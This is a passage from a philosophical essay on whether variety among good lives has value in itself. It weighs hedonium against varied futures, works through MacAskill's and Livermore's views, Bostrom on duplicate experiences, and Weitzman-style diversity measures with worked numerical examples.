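Even with step 1 in place, the conclusion concerns only monocultures whose lives are as numerous and as good as those in a varied civilization. Hedonium might contain far more welfare than a varied civilization built from the same matter. Suppose the civilization has a total welfare of 100 and the hedonium 300. The hedonium is better if variety raises the civilization's value by half, to 150, but worse if variety quadruples it to 400. The premise doesn't establish which of these is closer to the truth.

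### Premise 5: A simple target leaves something out

The strongest of the five arguments is about what a simple goal would fail to mention:

1. A good future needs several different things, and if any one of them is missing, most of the value is lost.
2. When someone optimizes the future very hard for a target, whatever the target omits will probably be missing.
3. A simple target probably omits at least one of the necessary things.
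4. So a future optimized for a simple target will probably lose most of its value.

Yudkowsky makes this kind of argument in *Value is Fragile*. He imagines three minds, each with nearly all human values but one gap. The first lacks boredom, so it finds a single superb experience and replays it forever. The second knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that the feelings are supposed to be about anything. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The third makes discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky adds that many gaps would do less damage, but that more than one would be enough by itself to make the future worthless.

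Only the future without boredom has to be repetitive. The deluded mind might experience a billion different false triumphs, and the unconscious discoverer might fill galaxies with intricate science. Yudkowsky calls the deluded mind's future "boring and repetitive" because its feeling of novelty is false, but false feelings can still differ from one day to the next. The mind lacks contact with reality, and the essay would have been clearer if he had made only that criticism.

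The targets in these examples aren't simple either. If a full statement of human values takes 1,000 bytes and the part about boredom takes 20, the mind without boredom still has a target of 980 bytes. That is far more complex than "make as much pleasure as possible", but the future is still ruined. Adding 20 bytes of instructions about the colour of lampposts wouldn't help. The future is ruined because part of human values was left out, and a short target is only a reason to suspect that something is missing.

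Yudkowsky doesn't equate complexity with value, although his readers sometimes do. He says he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand. He also compares giving up all our standards to collecting wood shavings in a heap, which would be very complex, and treating every pattern in it as equally good.

#### Whether one missing thing can ruin a future

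Step 1 is much stronger than the complexity of value thesis. People can value many things without thinking that each is indispensable. If the value of a future is the sum of five equally important goods, losing one of them removes a fifth of the total, and a future with the other four is still very good.

The result changes if the goods are multiplied together. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest such a model, with factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Suppose each factor is a number between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is their product. If four factors are 1 and the fifth is 0.01, the average is about 0.8 but the product is 0.01. If all five are 0.8, the average is nearly the same but the product is about 0.33, 33 times as much.

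They also consider the case where five factors vary independently and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future that is better than 75% of the others has a value of only 0.034, and one that is better than 99.9% of them has a value of about 0.48.

This is a model, not evidence that goods really do multiply. Forethought supports it by pointing to people for whom everything is going right except for chronic pain or severe depression. Their welfare may be closer to that of an average life than to the best lives. The example is persuasive about pain and depression, which spoil whatever else is going on. It's less clear that a lack of adventure spoils a life, or a lack of diversity spoils a world, in the same way, so each supposedly necessary item needs its own argument.

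Even if step 1 is true, a future that loses most of its possible value may still be a good one. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned that measuring futures as fractions of the best one makes low-scoring futures sound barren. Even without any harm or pain, our own world might achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value, but it would hardly be worthless. Yudkowsky therefore needs more than step 1 to reach his conclusion that such a future contains almost nothing of worth.

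#### Small errors and missing parts

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival, Katja Grace (2022) objects to the word "fragile". Yudkowsky's examples all set one component of human values to zero. We could show in the same way that human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but AI systems that learn from many photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, but a system that learns them from examples will probably get everything roughly right. Grace doesn't know of any slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She asks whether it would be a disaster to have a slightly different concept of justice, or to care slightly too much about satisfaction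 compared with joy.

The multiplicative model partly supports her. If one of five factors is 0, the product is 0. If all five are 0.95, the product is 0.77, so most of the value survives. But with 50 factors at 0.95, the product is only 0.08. Her reply is therefore convincing if only a few things are necessary, and less so if dozens are and a small error in each does separate damage.

Grace's reply does not save the case for hedonium. Someone who aims only at pleasure gives friendship and knowledge no weight at all, which is more than a small mistake about them. Her objection removes the claim that every imperfect target leads to disaster, but it leaves the argument against short lists intact.

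The closest thing Carlsmith finds to a formal argument for the more sweeping claim is "extremal Goodhart", the idea that two measures can agree over a familiar range of options but diverge at the extremes. Among the fruits in a forest, for example, the sweeter ones may well be more nourishing. But someone who searched all possible foods for the sweetest would end up with something like pure sugar, or an artificial sweetener with no nutritional value. In the same way, a slightly wrong standard of value might pick out good futures among ordinary ones, but select a worthless one when applied to every possible arrangement of matter.

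Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because its supporters need to say much more about when and why the two measures diverge. He also notes that it isn't specific to machines. Several of his friends would be content with endless repetitions of the best experience, or with life in a machine that gives people pleasant illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal future would be ruined. Hedonists might also disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, and each group would then regard the others' hedonium as a waste of a universe.

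Anyone who thinks tiny differences in values are ruinous should therefore expect most people's ideal futures to be nearly worthless by most other people's standards. That is hard to believe, and Carlsmith himself thinks a great many people would create something far better than paperclips. A more reasonable view is that some differences are ruinous and others aren't, in which case we have to look at what a particular target leaves out to tell which kind it is.

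#### When omitted things turn up anyway

Step 2 holds only if someone optimizes very hard. Yudkowsky argues that valuable things exist because something that values them acts to create them, but they can also arise as by-products. People who pursued only pleasure with today's means would still make friends, because friendship is one of the best sources of pleasure. In Bostrom's scenario, the friends disappear because the AI can produce pleasure more efficiently without them and looks for every gain in efficiency. The argument is therefore much weaker against a civilization that pursues a simple ideal half-heartedly, or that shares power with people who have other ideals, since those people may supply what the simple ideal omits.

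Step 3 is a claim about probability, and it too has limits. If a good future needs ten things, and a target has an independent 80% chance of covering each, it has only an 11% chance of covering all ten. But people don't choose their targets at random. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses aircraft as an analogy. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet flying machines are common because engineers set out to build them. A short target might likewise result from a long and careful search for what matters, and we would then have less reason to expect gaps.

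#### The hedonist's answer

Hedonists think that such a search has already succeeded, and that their short target leaves out nothing of value. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason why a civilization shouldn't turn itself into orgasmium once it had met its other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that if conscious experience is all that matters, a rich future of striving, achievement and friendship wastes a tremendous amount of resources.

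A critic can't answer this with the omission argument, because the hedonist rejects step 1. Citing the shortness of the hedonist's target again assumes the conclusion. To make progress, the critic has to name something the target omits and give a reason to think it necessary. Contact with reality is probably the best candidate, since many people would refuse to swap their friends for a perfect illusion of friendship. The hedonist can answer that these people refuse out of habit or fear. The dispute is then about friendship and illusion, which is what the two sides should be arguing about.

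Hedonists can still learn from the fragility argument, because they need a definition of pleasure before they can fill the universe with it. If the definition is wrong and the resulting machinery feels nothing, the future is worthless by the hedonists' own standard.

### Rewriting a faulty paragraph

Here is an invented paragraph of a familiar kind:

> Human values are complex, so we should hope for a rich future. A civilization spread across a thousand star systems, with millions of languages, art forms and types of mind, would be vastly more complex than a universe of identical pleasure machines, and therefore vastly better.

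"Complex" describes our values in the first sentence and the contents of the universe in the second. "Rich" suggests that the civilization is good before the author has given any reason to think so. Nothing in the paragraph tells us whether the types of mind are conscious, or whether they are happy. The author could repair it with any of the five premises, but would have to choose one, because each calls for different facts about the civilization. A version that relies on omission might read:

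A good future needs pleasure, friendship and knowledge of the real world, and it loses most of its value if any of these is missing. The builders of a universe of identical pleasure machines would aim only at pleasure, and would leave out friendship and knowledge to save resources. Their universe would therefore lose most of the value it could have had, though it might still be better than nothing. A civilization spread across a thousand star systems would avoid this loss if its inhabitants were happy, had real friends and understood the world they lived in. We can't find out whether this is so by counting their languages and art forms. Anyone who thinks only pleasure is good in itself will reject the opening premise, and we would have to persuade them that friendship and knowledge matter even when they make nobody happier.

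## Deciding whether variety among good lives matters in itself

The claim that variety adds value among good things still needs a defence. From here on, we will assume that every life in every world we compare is good for the person who lives it. This excludes empty and miserable futures, so we can consider variety alone.

### Two pairs of worlds

MacAskill's draft of the saturation view for Forethought opens with two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and almost all of them differ widely from one another in body, personality, interests and achievements. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history. MacAskill thinks Variety is the better world.

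Livermore asks a similar question with an example he calls Copied Colonies. A society sends ships with frozen embryos to other stars, where robots raise the first generation and each ship becomes a permanent home for about a million people. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits one set of a million embryos into identical sets, so every ship has the same founders. This is much easier, so the society can build many more ships. Under the Unique Plan, it builds fewer ships, but each has different founders.

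Livermore then removes the ordinary reasons for preferring the Unique Plan. Different populations might be better insurance against unexpected dangers, but he supposes that the extra colonies more than make up for this. Colonists might think less of their own projects if near-copies of them were doing the same things elsewhere, but he supposes they don't care. He also measures welfare by pleasure or by people's actual preferences, which rules out the reply that the colonists are worse off because they ought to care. He still sees reason to favour the Unique Plan because its people have more varied experiences.

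The two examples hold different things fixed:

| | Variety and Homogeneity | Copied Colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Equal | Higher under the Identical Plan |
| Welfare per person | Slightly higher in Homogeneity | Equal |
| Total welfare | Higher in Homogeneity | Higher under the Identical Plan |
| Neighbours | Copies of oneself in Homogeneity | Many different people under both plans |

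In both examples, choosing the varied world means giving up some welfare. The last row also matters, because someone might recoil from Homogeneity on the grounds that its inhabitants could only ever meet people identical to themselves, and that is no reason to reject the Identical Plan.

### Why most theories favour the copies

Almost every well-known theory of how to rank populations puts Homogeneity above Variety. MacAskill derives this ranking from two principles:

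- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second, and someone is better off, then the first world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Three people are enough to show how the proof works. Suppose that their welfare in Variety is 98, 99 and 100.

1. Imagine a third world, Variety\*, with the same three people leading the same kinds of life as in Variety, except that each now has a welfare of 100.
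2. Nobody is worse off in Variety\* than in Variety, and two people are better off. By Pareto, Variety\* is better than Variety.
3. Homogeneity contains three copies of the best-off person, so its welfare levels are also 100, 100 and 100.
4. Variety\* and Homogeneity therefore have the same number of people at each level. By Anonymity, they are equally good.
5. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

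Total and average welfare are both higher in Homogeneity, so this result follows from theories that maximize either one. Egalitarians have no reason to object either, because, as Forethought points out, Homogeneity is perfectly equal.

Anyone who prefers Variety has to reject one of the principles, and Anonymity is the easier one to reject in this proof. It combines impartiality, the idea that it doesn't matter who has which life, with the idea that nothing about a life matters except its level of welfare. A person who values variety has to reject only the second idea. They can keep impartiality, because if Ann and Bob swapped lives, the world would be exactly as varied as before.

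Now suppose the same three people could either lead their own lives, at 98, 99 and 100, or all lead the same kind of life at 100. Here Pareto alone favours the uniform world. Livermore accepts that people who value variety must sometimes violate Pareto, since otherwise variety could only break ties.

MacAskill and Livermore both keep versions of the principles that apply only when two worlds are equally varied. MacAskill compares valuing variety to valuing the natural environment. Someone who values nature will also deny that making everyone slightly better off must make a world better if much of nature has disappeared. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that valuing variety is coherent, not that we have reason to do it.

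### A wonderful moment that never happens

MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight far better than anything anyone has ever experienced. People would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. But another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce, so the builders of the future repeat that one almost endlessly and the first never happens. To MacAskill, this feels like a tremendous loss.

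Everyone in this world has the better moment, so the word "loss" is misleading if it suggests that someone has lost something. The example also supports less variety than it may seem to. Suppose the two moments are worth 100 and 99, and there is room for a trillion moments. Swapping in the neglected moment once lowers the total by one unit out of 100 trillion, which is hardly a sacrifice, but it leaves almost every moment the same. We could swap in other neglected moments too, but these would get gradually worse, so each swap would lower the total by more, and we can't work out from the intuition when to stop.

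A commenter on MacAskill's summary of the Forethought draft rewrote the example with torture. If a world already contains endless repetitions of a torture very slightly less bad than the worst possible one, nobody thinks that adding the worst one would improve it. The commenter doubted that we could justify valuing variety only among good things, as Livermore does. But leaving out a certain joy deprives a world of something good, unlike leaving out a certain torture. Still, the example shows that we don't value completeness as such.

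### One life and many lives

MacAskill begins his next argument by asking you to imagine living for an extraordinarily long time. You can either repeat the best possible moment forever or have a wide range of wonderful experiences. He stipulates that the repeated moment never becomes boring. He thinks most of us would still choose the range of experiences, and so want variety within a life for its own sake.

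MacAskill uses an old device for making ethics impartial to get from one life to many. The philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare suggested judging an outcome by imagining that you would live through every life in it. If you would want variety in that sequence of lives, you have some reason to want it in the world. MacAskill doesn't claim that the right trade-offs between lives are exactly the same as those within a life.

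This is probably the best argument for variety, but it has several weak points, including the stipulation about boredom. Another commenter on the summary observed that nothing in human experience resembles a pleasure that never fades, so we may be unable to imagine one properly and may imagine boredom despite the stipulation.

Another problem with the analogy is that someone who lived every life in turn might remember the earlier ones, whereas real people don't remember each other's lives. The analogy is closer if you forget everything after each life. Eating the same delicious ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, seems about twice as good as eating it once. But a musician who wrote a song, forgot it and then wrote the same song again would seem to have wasted the second effort. So even with amnesia, variety may still be preferable in creative work, but not in simple pleasures.

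People also want some things in their lives to stay the same. Many would rather spend fifty years married to one person than ten years with each of five. If we applied that preference to the whole world, we would have a reason to want everyone to have similar marriages. The analogy supports uniformity in some respects and variety in others.

A deeper objection is that variety makes a life richer for the person living it, but no one experiences all the variety in a world. MacAskill, replying to readers of the Forethought draft, says that utilitarians have never treated the boundaries between persons as fundamental, and suggests that morally we may all be living one life. People who reject utilitarianism for ignoring those boundaries will have the same reason to reject his view. One reader of the Forethought newsletter thought the complaint about ignoring boundaries applied more strongly to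 MacAskill than to traditional utilitarians, who count each person's happiness in full, however many others are happy in the same way.

### Replicas and the principle of plenitude

Michelangelo's *David* added more to the world than any of its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. MacAskill suggests that lives and experiences may be similar, with the first of a kind having special value and each further copy having less.

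But other differences may explain these examples. The first explorers had no proven route to follow, and Michelangelo had to design the statue as well as carve it. A replica of a statue also does little for anyone who can already see the original, whereas a second happy person enjoys being alive too. Bennett noticed the same difference between copies of a book and happy people.

The commenter who rewrote the torture example also doubted that creating something new is valuable in itself. If a polar bear takes a route that no bear has taken before, and its welfare is the same as on any other route, the novelty seems to be worth nothing. A defender of variety could answer that the bear's experience is almost the same as on its usual route. That is a good answer, but it means that newness alone doesn't count and we have to decide which differences between experiences do.

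MacAskill also appeals to a tradition that the historian Arthur Lovejoy named the principle of plenitude. In its strongest form, the principle is that everything that can exist does exist. Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz used versions of it to explain why a perfect creator would make so many kinds of thing and not just the best kind. Thomas Aquinas argued in Question 47 of his *Summa Theologiae* that God made creatures to share and represent his goodness, and made many different ones because no single creature could represent it adequately.

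This long history shows that MacAskill's intuition isn't a personal quirk, but it gives the intuition little independent support. Aquinas's reason depends on a divine goodness for creatures to represent. It also applies to creatures that feel nothing, so it isn't specifically about good lives. And these thinkers were trying to explain a world they already knew was diverse.

An all-powerful creator also faces an easier choice than we do. MacAskill makes this point about a modern story in which God explains why he created the suffering biblical figure Job. God can make another worthwhile being without giving up anything else, so he only has to ask whether it is better than nothing. Our resources are limited, so each new kind of life takes the place of something else, perhaps another copy of a better life. We could therefore accept that God would create every good kind of being and still think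 we should concentrate on the best.

### Whether anyone benefits from variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley found it obvious that Homogeneity is better. In a comment on MacAskill's newsletter, he argued that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes the universe more varied but leaves some particular person worse off and nobody better off. He quoted Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that the question about a utopia is "How good is it to live in?", not how interesting it is to look at.

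Choosing Variety harms someone only if the same people would exist in both worlds. Someone with a different body, personality and life history is plausibly a different person, in which case the choice harms nobody. But this only partly answers Thornley's argument, because he could use an example in which the people are the same.

A 2026 critic of MacAskill's saturation view imagines two people, A and B, who live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other's existence. In one world, A gets an hour-long foot massage while B eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. All of these experiences are equally good for the people who have them. Neither A nor B has any reason to prefer one world to the other, yet on MacAskill's theory the varied world is better. The critic thinks it could be better only for an imaginary spectator who looks into both rooms.

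The rooms isolate variety better than either earlier example because welfare is the same in both worlds. MacAskill's theory would give variety almost no weight here, since it discounts near-copies heavily only when there are very many, but the critic could ask the same question about a trillion rooms. Now suppose that the massage is worth only 9.9 to A and the meal 10. If variety is ever more than a tiebreaker, then in some case of this kind we should choose the massage for A even though A would be better off with the meal.

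MacAskill replies to Thornley that the claim concerns the pattern of value in the world, not benefits to individuals. If we rule out such claims from the start, we also have to deny that art, knowledge or the natural environment can be valuable apart from what they do for anyone. He adds that the same objection could be made on behalf of a moment in your life. If you choose a varied life, some moments are less good than they could have been, but this doesn't show that you chose badly. This second part of the reply has the same weakness as the argument from one life, because you live through all the moments of your life, but nobody lives all the lives in the world.

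The critic is willing to accept the drawback that MacAskill describes, and proposes that we restate every claim about value in terms of what some being feels. This test is much stricter than Thornley's objection. Thornley can say that a person with false friends is worse off even if they never find out, but on the critic's test, an undetected illusion makes nothing worse unless it eventually affects how someone feels. People who oppose hedonium because its friendships are unreal therefore can't use the test against variety without giving up their own objection.

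#### Whether adding up welfare also needs a spectator

Nobody feels the total welfare of a world, just as nobody feels its variety. So if the critic can add up welfare from outside the world, it seems that MacAskill can compare lives from there too. The critic finds this puzzling but sees a difference between tallying value and helping to decide it. Adding up welfare uses only what is present in the experiences, such as how pleasant they are and how long they last, whereas discounting a joy because others resemble it depends on a relation that nobody feels.

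One commenter correctly replied that counting is also a method that somebody has to choose. Adding and averaging give different answers about whether two people with a welfare of 2 are better than one with 3, and we can't determine which method to use from the experiences alone. But the critic is right that when we add, a person's contribution to the total depends only on that person's life. If variety matters, it also depends on what happens to strangers, who may live in another galaxy. A deeply happy life might then add almost nothing to the world because enough similar lives exist far away, and we might never be able to find out whether they do.

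Equality raises the same issue. Suppose the people in the sealed rooms have a welfare of 2 and 10 in one world, and 6 each in another. Many people prefer the equal world, although the total is 12 in both and nobody inside can notice the inequality. The critic answers that here at least each person's welfare changes. This is true, but one person gains 4 and the other loses 4, so we still need a reason to call the change an improvement. The reason might be that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off, which depends only on each person's own level, or it might be that equality is good in itself.

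Equality in that second sense is, like variety, a pattern that no individual experiences, and Livermore himself compares the two. Anyone who values equality for its own sake can't reject variety simply because nobody experiences it, though someone who values neither pattern can consistently reject both.

### Whether the intuition tracks something else

People who deny that variety matters in itself need to explain why Variety looks better to so many of us. They usually say that we are responding to the benefits variety normally brings, such as relief from boredom, safety and a hedge against moral mistakes.

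MacAskill accepts that variety is often useful for such reasons, but says that Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he allows for them. A sceptic will doubt that he has allowed for them fully, and neither can settle the matter by introspection. Changing the example in stages may help. If you stop preferring the Unique Plan once Livermore says that the colonists don't care about their copies, you were probably concerned about the colonists. A preference that hardly changes as he removes one ordinary reason after another is harder to attribute to those reasons.

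The critic's more general reason for suspicion is that every value people have proposed apart from anyone's welfare, such as beauty, wilderness or diversity, is pleasant to think about. This would be odd if these values had nothing to do with observers. But people would hardly recommend something that repelled them, even if it were good. Other people's happiness is also pleasant to think about, and that is no evidence that it lacks value.

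Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* presents a more ambitious version of the argument from usefulness. It draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought people need "experiments in living" because nobody can work out in advance which way of life will suit them. On this view, MacAskill is right to prefer the varied future but wrong to treat variety as an end, since people discover what is worth caring about only by living in different ways.

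This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have already found the best life. But it challenges the assumption that we know how good the lives in Homogeneity are, so it doesn't help us decide what to think if we do know.

#### Copies of a very rich life

Some readers of the draft think there is nothing to explain, because they believe a monoculture of the best life really is the best future. MacAskill concedes that his theory probably won't do much to persuade them. Their position is more attractive than the usual picture of hedonium suggests, because the copied life need not be monotonous.

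One reader of the newsletter imagined a "master of all trades", whose life includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship, art and moral effort, all at close to the highest possible level. A universe containing only copies of this life would lack, for example, the life of a monk-like artist devoted to a single kind of painting. The reader wondered whether that loss matters much. If it does, every slightly different specialist may add value too, and we could end up collecting variations for their own sake.

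This is a difficult case for people who value variety. They can plausibly say that a lifelong obsession feels different from an occasional afternoon of painting. They can also admit that a universe of such rich lives already contains most of the variety worth having. But then they have much less reason to object to a monoculture as such, and should instead criticize the repetition of a thin life or a single moment.

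### Whether exact duplicates are separate experiences

We have assumed so far that a million identical lives count as a million separate lives. Some philosophers would deny this, and whether they are right is easy to confuse with whether variety matters. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. On the view he calls Duplication, there are two indistinguishable experiences, and on the view he calls Unification, there is only one.

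Bostrom defends Duplication with three arguments:

- If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no additional pain, so there would be nothing wrong with it on that score. It is hard to believe that torture becomes harmless because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else.
- The universe may well be infinite, and then every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. On Unification, nothing we do could create any new pain or pleasure.
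- In such a universe, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation incorrectly and get 3.1 kelvin when it is really 2.7. Our own reading of 2.7 is evidence because correct readings are far more common than mistaken ones. On Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, so correct readings would be no more common than mistaken ones.

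Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, takes the opposite side. He imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious next to each other while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to change places at any stage, but by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that you are one person with both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that at every moment of the exchange, each brain supports its own stream of experience, whatever we say about which brain has moved. The example therefore gives us no reason to count one stream instead of two.

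If Unification were true, we could prefer Variety without valuing variety in itself. A million people with an average welfare of 99 would have a total welfare of 99 million, while a million exact copies with a welfare of 100 would have a total of only 100. But giving each copy a slightly different shade of wallpaper would restore nearly all the missing welfare in Homogeneity. MacAskill considered basing his theory on Unification and decided against it partly for this reason. In his view, a second exact copy of a blissful life is worth almost as much as the first, and so is a copy with different wallpaper.

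Duplication doesn't settle the question of variety either, because two separate experiences might be worth less than twice as much as one. Wei Dai raises this possibility in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. Suppose that all of us live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running. The people in charge are nearly out of money and can do one of two things:

- They can keep one copy running for certain and shut down the other 99.
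- They can take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

The expected number of surviving copies is one in either case, so someone who only adds up welfare should be indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain because the extra copies seem to add little. In the comments, he asked whether this preference comes from a partial belief in Unification or from a separate ethical judgement that two identical experiences aren't worth twice as much as one.

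The preference for keeping one simulation for certain might come from neither. To find out, we should ask the same question about 100 simulations that are equally good but entirely different. Someone who would still keep one for certain may just think it especially important that something survives. A person is treating copies as less valuable only if they would gamble with the different simulations but not with the identical ones.

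### Objecting to a monoculture without valuing variety

Someone who decides that variety has no value in itself can still find a lot wrong with Homogeneity. One commenter on MacAskill's replies pointed out that welfare may depend on a person's surroundings as well as what happens in their head. If good relationships make a life better, and a relationship with your duplicate is worth less than one with someone different, then a world of copies can't give its inhabitants the best lives.

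A newsletter reader turned this into a dilemma. The best-off person in Variety has friends, but in Homogeneity those friends don't exist, because everyone is a copy of that one person. Either the copies imagine their friends and are radically deceived about their own lives, or they know that they have only duplicates for company. On many theories of welfare, they are worse off than the original either way. The proof from Pareto and Anonymity is still valid, but it no longer gives us a reason to make copies of the best-off person, because the copies wouldn't have the welfare that the proof assumes.

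Other objections also rest on welfare alone:

- Wilhelm von Humboldt, whom Cosmos Institute quotes alongside Mill, thought that even free people develop less when their situations are too uniform. Growing up among copies might stunt everyone.
- People may want to be distinctive, or may value their own achievements less if countless others have the same ones. Frustrating these wishes can lower their welfare.
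- Several very different kinds of life might be equally good and cost the same to produce. A varied world would then involve no loss of welfare, and any of the practical reasons for variety could tip the balance.

Someone might also just prefer a varied future, as people prefer one style of music to another. They can work towards the future they like without claiming that it is better, though they will have few arguments to offer people with different tastes.

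Most of these objections are no longer convincing if we copy whole communities instead of single people. Each copied colony in Livermore's example has about a million different inhabitants, who can make friends, compete and learn from one another, and who don't care what happens around other stars. The commenter who first raised the point about relationships accepted this, and thought that repeatedly copying an improved version of the Earth was not obviously worse than a more diverse universe. Someone who would choose the Identical Plan for the sake of the extra lives probably cares about variety only for what it does for people. Anyone who would still give up those lives for the Unique Plan needs to decide how many lives the extra variety is worth.

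## Choosing a rule that counts variety only among good lives

A rule for trading welfare against variety has to specify which experiences count as different, how different they are, and how much welfare the difference is worth. It also has to satisfy the anti-sadism constraint, so it can't favor suffering for being rare. Livermore has outlined one such rule, and MacAskill is developing another with the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

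### Variety beside welfare and equality

Livermore calls his theory heteric welfarism, after the Greek word for "different". Welfarists judge a world by how its subjects fare. Many care about both total welfare and how equally people share it. Livermore also cares about the variety of the experiences that make up that welfare.

On this theory, the extinction of the Neanderthals was a grave loss, because they probably experienced the world quite differently from us. The theory gives no similar reason to save a rare plant that feels nothing, unless animals or people would have less varied experiences without it. It does give us some reason to create new kinds of minds, through synthetic biology or perhaps as AI systems, if they would have good experiences unlike any so far. Livermore adds that the risks could outweigh this reason.

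He leaves open how much variety is worth, and the answer can change which world ranks higher. Suppose that a uniform world has a welfare of 100 and a variety of 2, while a varied world has a welfare of 90 and a variety of 12. If a unit of variety is worth half a unit of welfare, the uniform world scores higher, by 101 to 96, but if it is worth five units, the varied world does, by 150 to 110.

### Measuring variety with three animals

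We could measure variety by counting kinds, such as species. Livermore objects that two species of ant would then count for as much as one species of ant and one of primate. He prefers an approach from economics. In *On Diversity*, Weitzman (1992) showed how to calculate the diversity of a collection from the distance between each pair of things in it.

Nobody has measured distances between experiences, but Livermore thinks that some rough comparisons are uncontroversial. A horse's experiences are closer to another horse's than to a cat's, and closer to a cat's than to an octopus's. Let's make up numbers that fit: 2 between horse and cat, 9 between cat and octopus, and 10 between horse and octopus. As Livermore describes the index, we calculate it like this:

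1. Pick any animal, say the horse.
2. Add the animal nearest to it and write down the distance. This is the cat, at 2.
3. Add whichever remaining animal is nearest to any of those already chosen, and write down that distance. The octopus is 9 from the cat and 10 from the horse, so we write 9.
4. When no animals are left, add up the distances. The result is 11.

A second horse with identical experiences is at a distance of 0 from the first, so adding it leaves the total at 11. *Query Answering Under Volume-Based Diversity Functions* (Arenas, Merkl and colleagues, 2025) lists this "twin property" among the tests that a measure of diversity should pass. Simpler measures can fail it. Adding up the distances between all the pairs, for example, gives 21 for the three animals but 33 with the second horse, because the second horse is 2 from the cat and 10 from the octopus.

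But Livermore's description doesn't match Weitzman's definition. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, defines the diversity V of a collection S as

V(S) = the largest value, over all members i, of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)]

where d(i, S without i) is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour among the rest. We take out one member at a time, work out the sum in brackets, and keep the largest result. If a single animal has a diversity of 0, the diversity of a pair is just the distance between them, and the three animals give:

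- Taking out the octopus: 2 + 9 = 11
- Taking out the horse: 9 + 2 = 11
- Taking out the cat: 10 + 2 = 12

The diversity is therefore 12. Livermore's procedure finds the smallest total we can get by adding the animals in any order, while Weitzman's definition uses the largest.

The choice of method can determine whether adding a good life raises or lowers diversity. Imagine three good lives, devoted to music, sport and scholarship, each at a distance of 10 from the other two. Both methods give a diversity of 20. Now add an all-rounder at a distance of 6 from each specialist. Diversity rises to 26 on Weitzman's definition but falls to 18 on Livermore's procedure, which now connects the specialists through the all-rounder in three steps of 6. A new kind of good life should never make a world less varied, so heteric welfarists should use Weitzman's definition. This change leaves the rest of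 Livermore's theory intact.

Weitzman's index has problems of its own:

- A newcomer can count for more in a larger collection, as Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, point out. The horse adds 2 to a world with only a cat, but 3 to a world with a cat and an octopus, since 12 − 9 = 3. We would expect a newcomer to add less when more is already there.
- Some differences have no effect. Dowden (2011), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, gives an example in which two collections tie although one seems more diverse. Similarly, if the cat were only 8.5 from the octopus, our three animals would be more alike, but the index would still be 12.
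- Calculating the index exactly is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every large collection, and there probably isn't one.

The order in which things are added makes no difference if the two largest distances among any three of them are equal, as on a simple evolutionary tree. But experiences may not form a tree. Nehring and Puppe give the example of whales, which are mammals like rhinoceroses but live in the ocean like sharks.

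They prefer to count features. Suppose that each animal has ten features. The horse and the cat share eight, the cat and the octopus share one, and the horse and the octopus share none. If the distance between two animals is the number of features that only one of them has, these numbers give the distances we made up. The three animals have 21 different features between them, whatever order we count them in. A second identical horse adds none, and the first horse adds two to the cat's features whether or not there is an octopus. This seems a better measure than either version of the distance index, if we can list the features of an experience.

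### Counting experiences or counting lives

A heteric welfarist must also decide whether the varied things are single experiences or whole lives. Livermore illustrates the choice with two worlds, in which three people each have three experiences, one after another:

| | Abe | Betty | Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Y | X, Z, Z |
| Right World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |

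All the experiences are equally good, and every kind occurs three times in each world. If we count experiences, the two worlds are equally varied. If we count lives, Left World has three different ones, while Right World has no variety because everyone leads the same life.

To put a number on Left World, we need a measure of the distance between lives. Livermore suggests treating a life as a distribution over experiences and using a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts another. This fails when we apply it directly to his own table, because the divergence between Abe and Betty is infinite. Abe has experience Z a third of the time, but Betty never has it, so her distribution gives it a probability of zero.

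It is simpler and works better to measure distance as the share of time that one person would have to spend differently to match the other. Abe is then 1/3 from both Betty and Caleb, who are 2/3 from each other. Weitzman's definition gives Left World a diversity of 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and Right World a diversity of 0. Both ways of comparing lives ignore the order of events, so a life that steadily improves would count the same as one that steadily declines.

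Livermore leans towards counting lives because the experiences in a life are so closely connected that it may be impossible to isolate one. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences. He worries that if we count lives, we will have to help people with very unusual lives before people with ordinary ones, even if the ordinary people are worse off and we could help them more.

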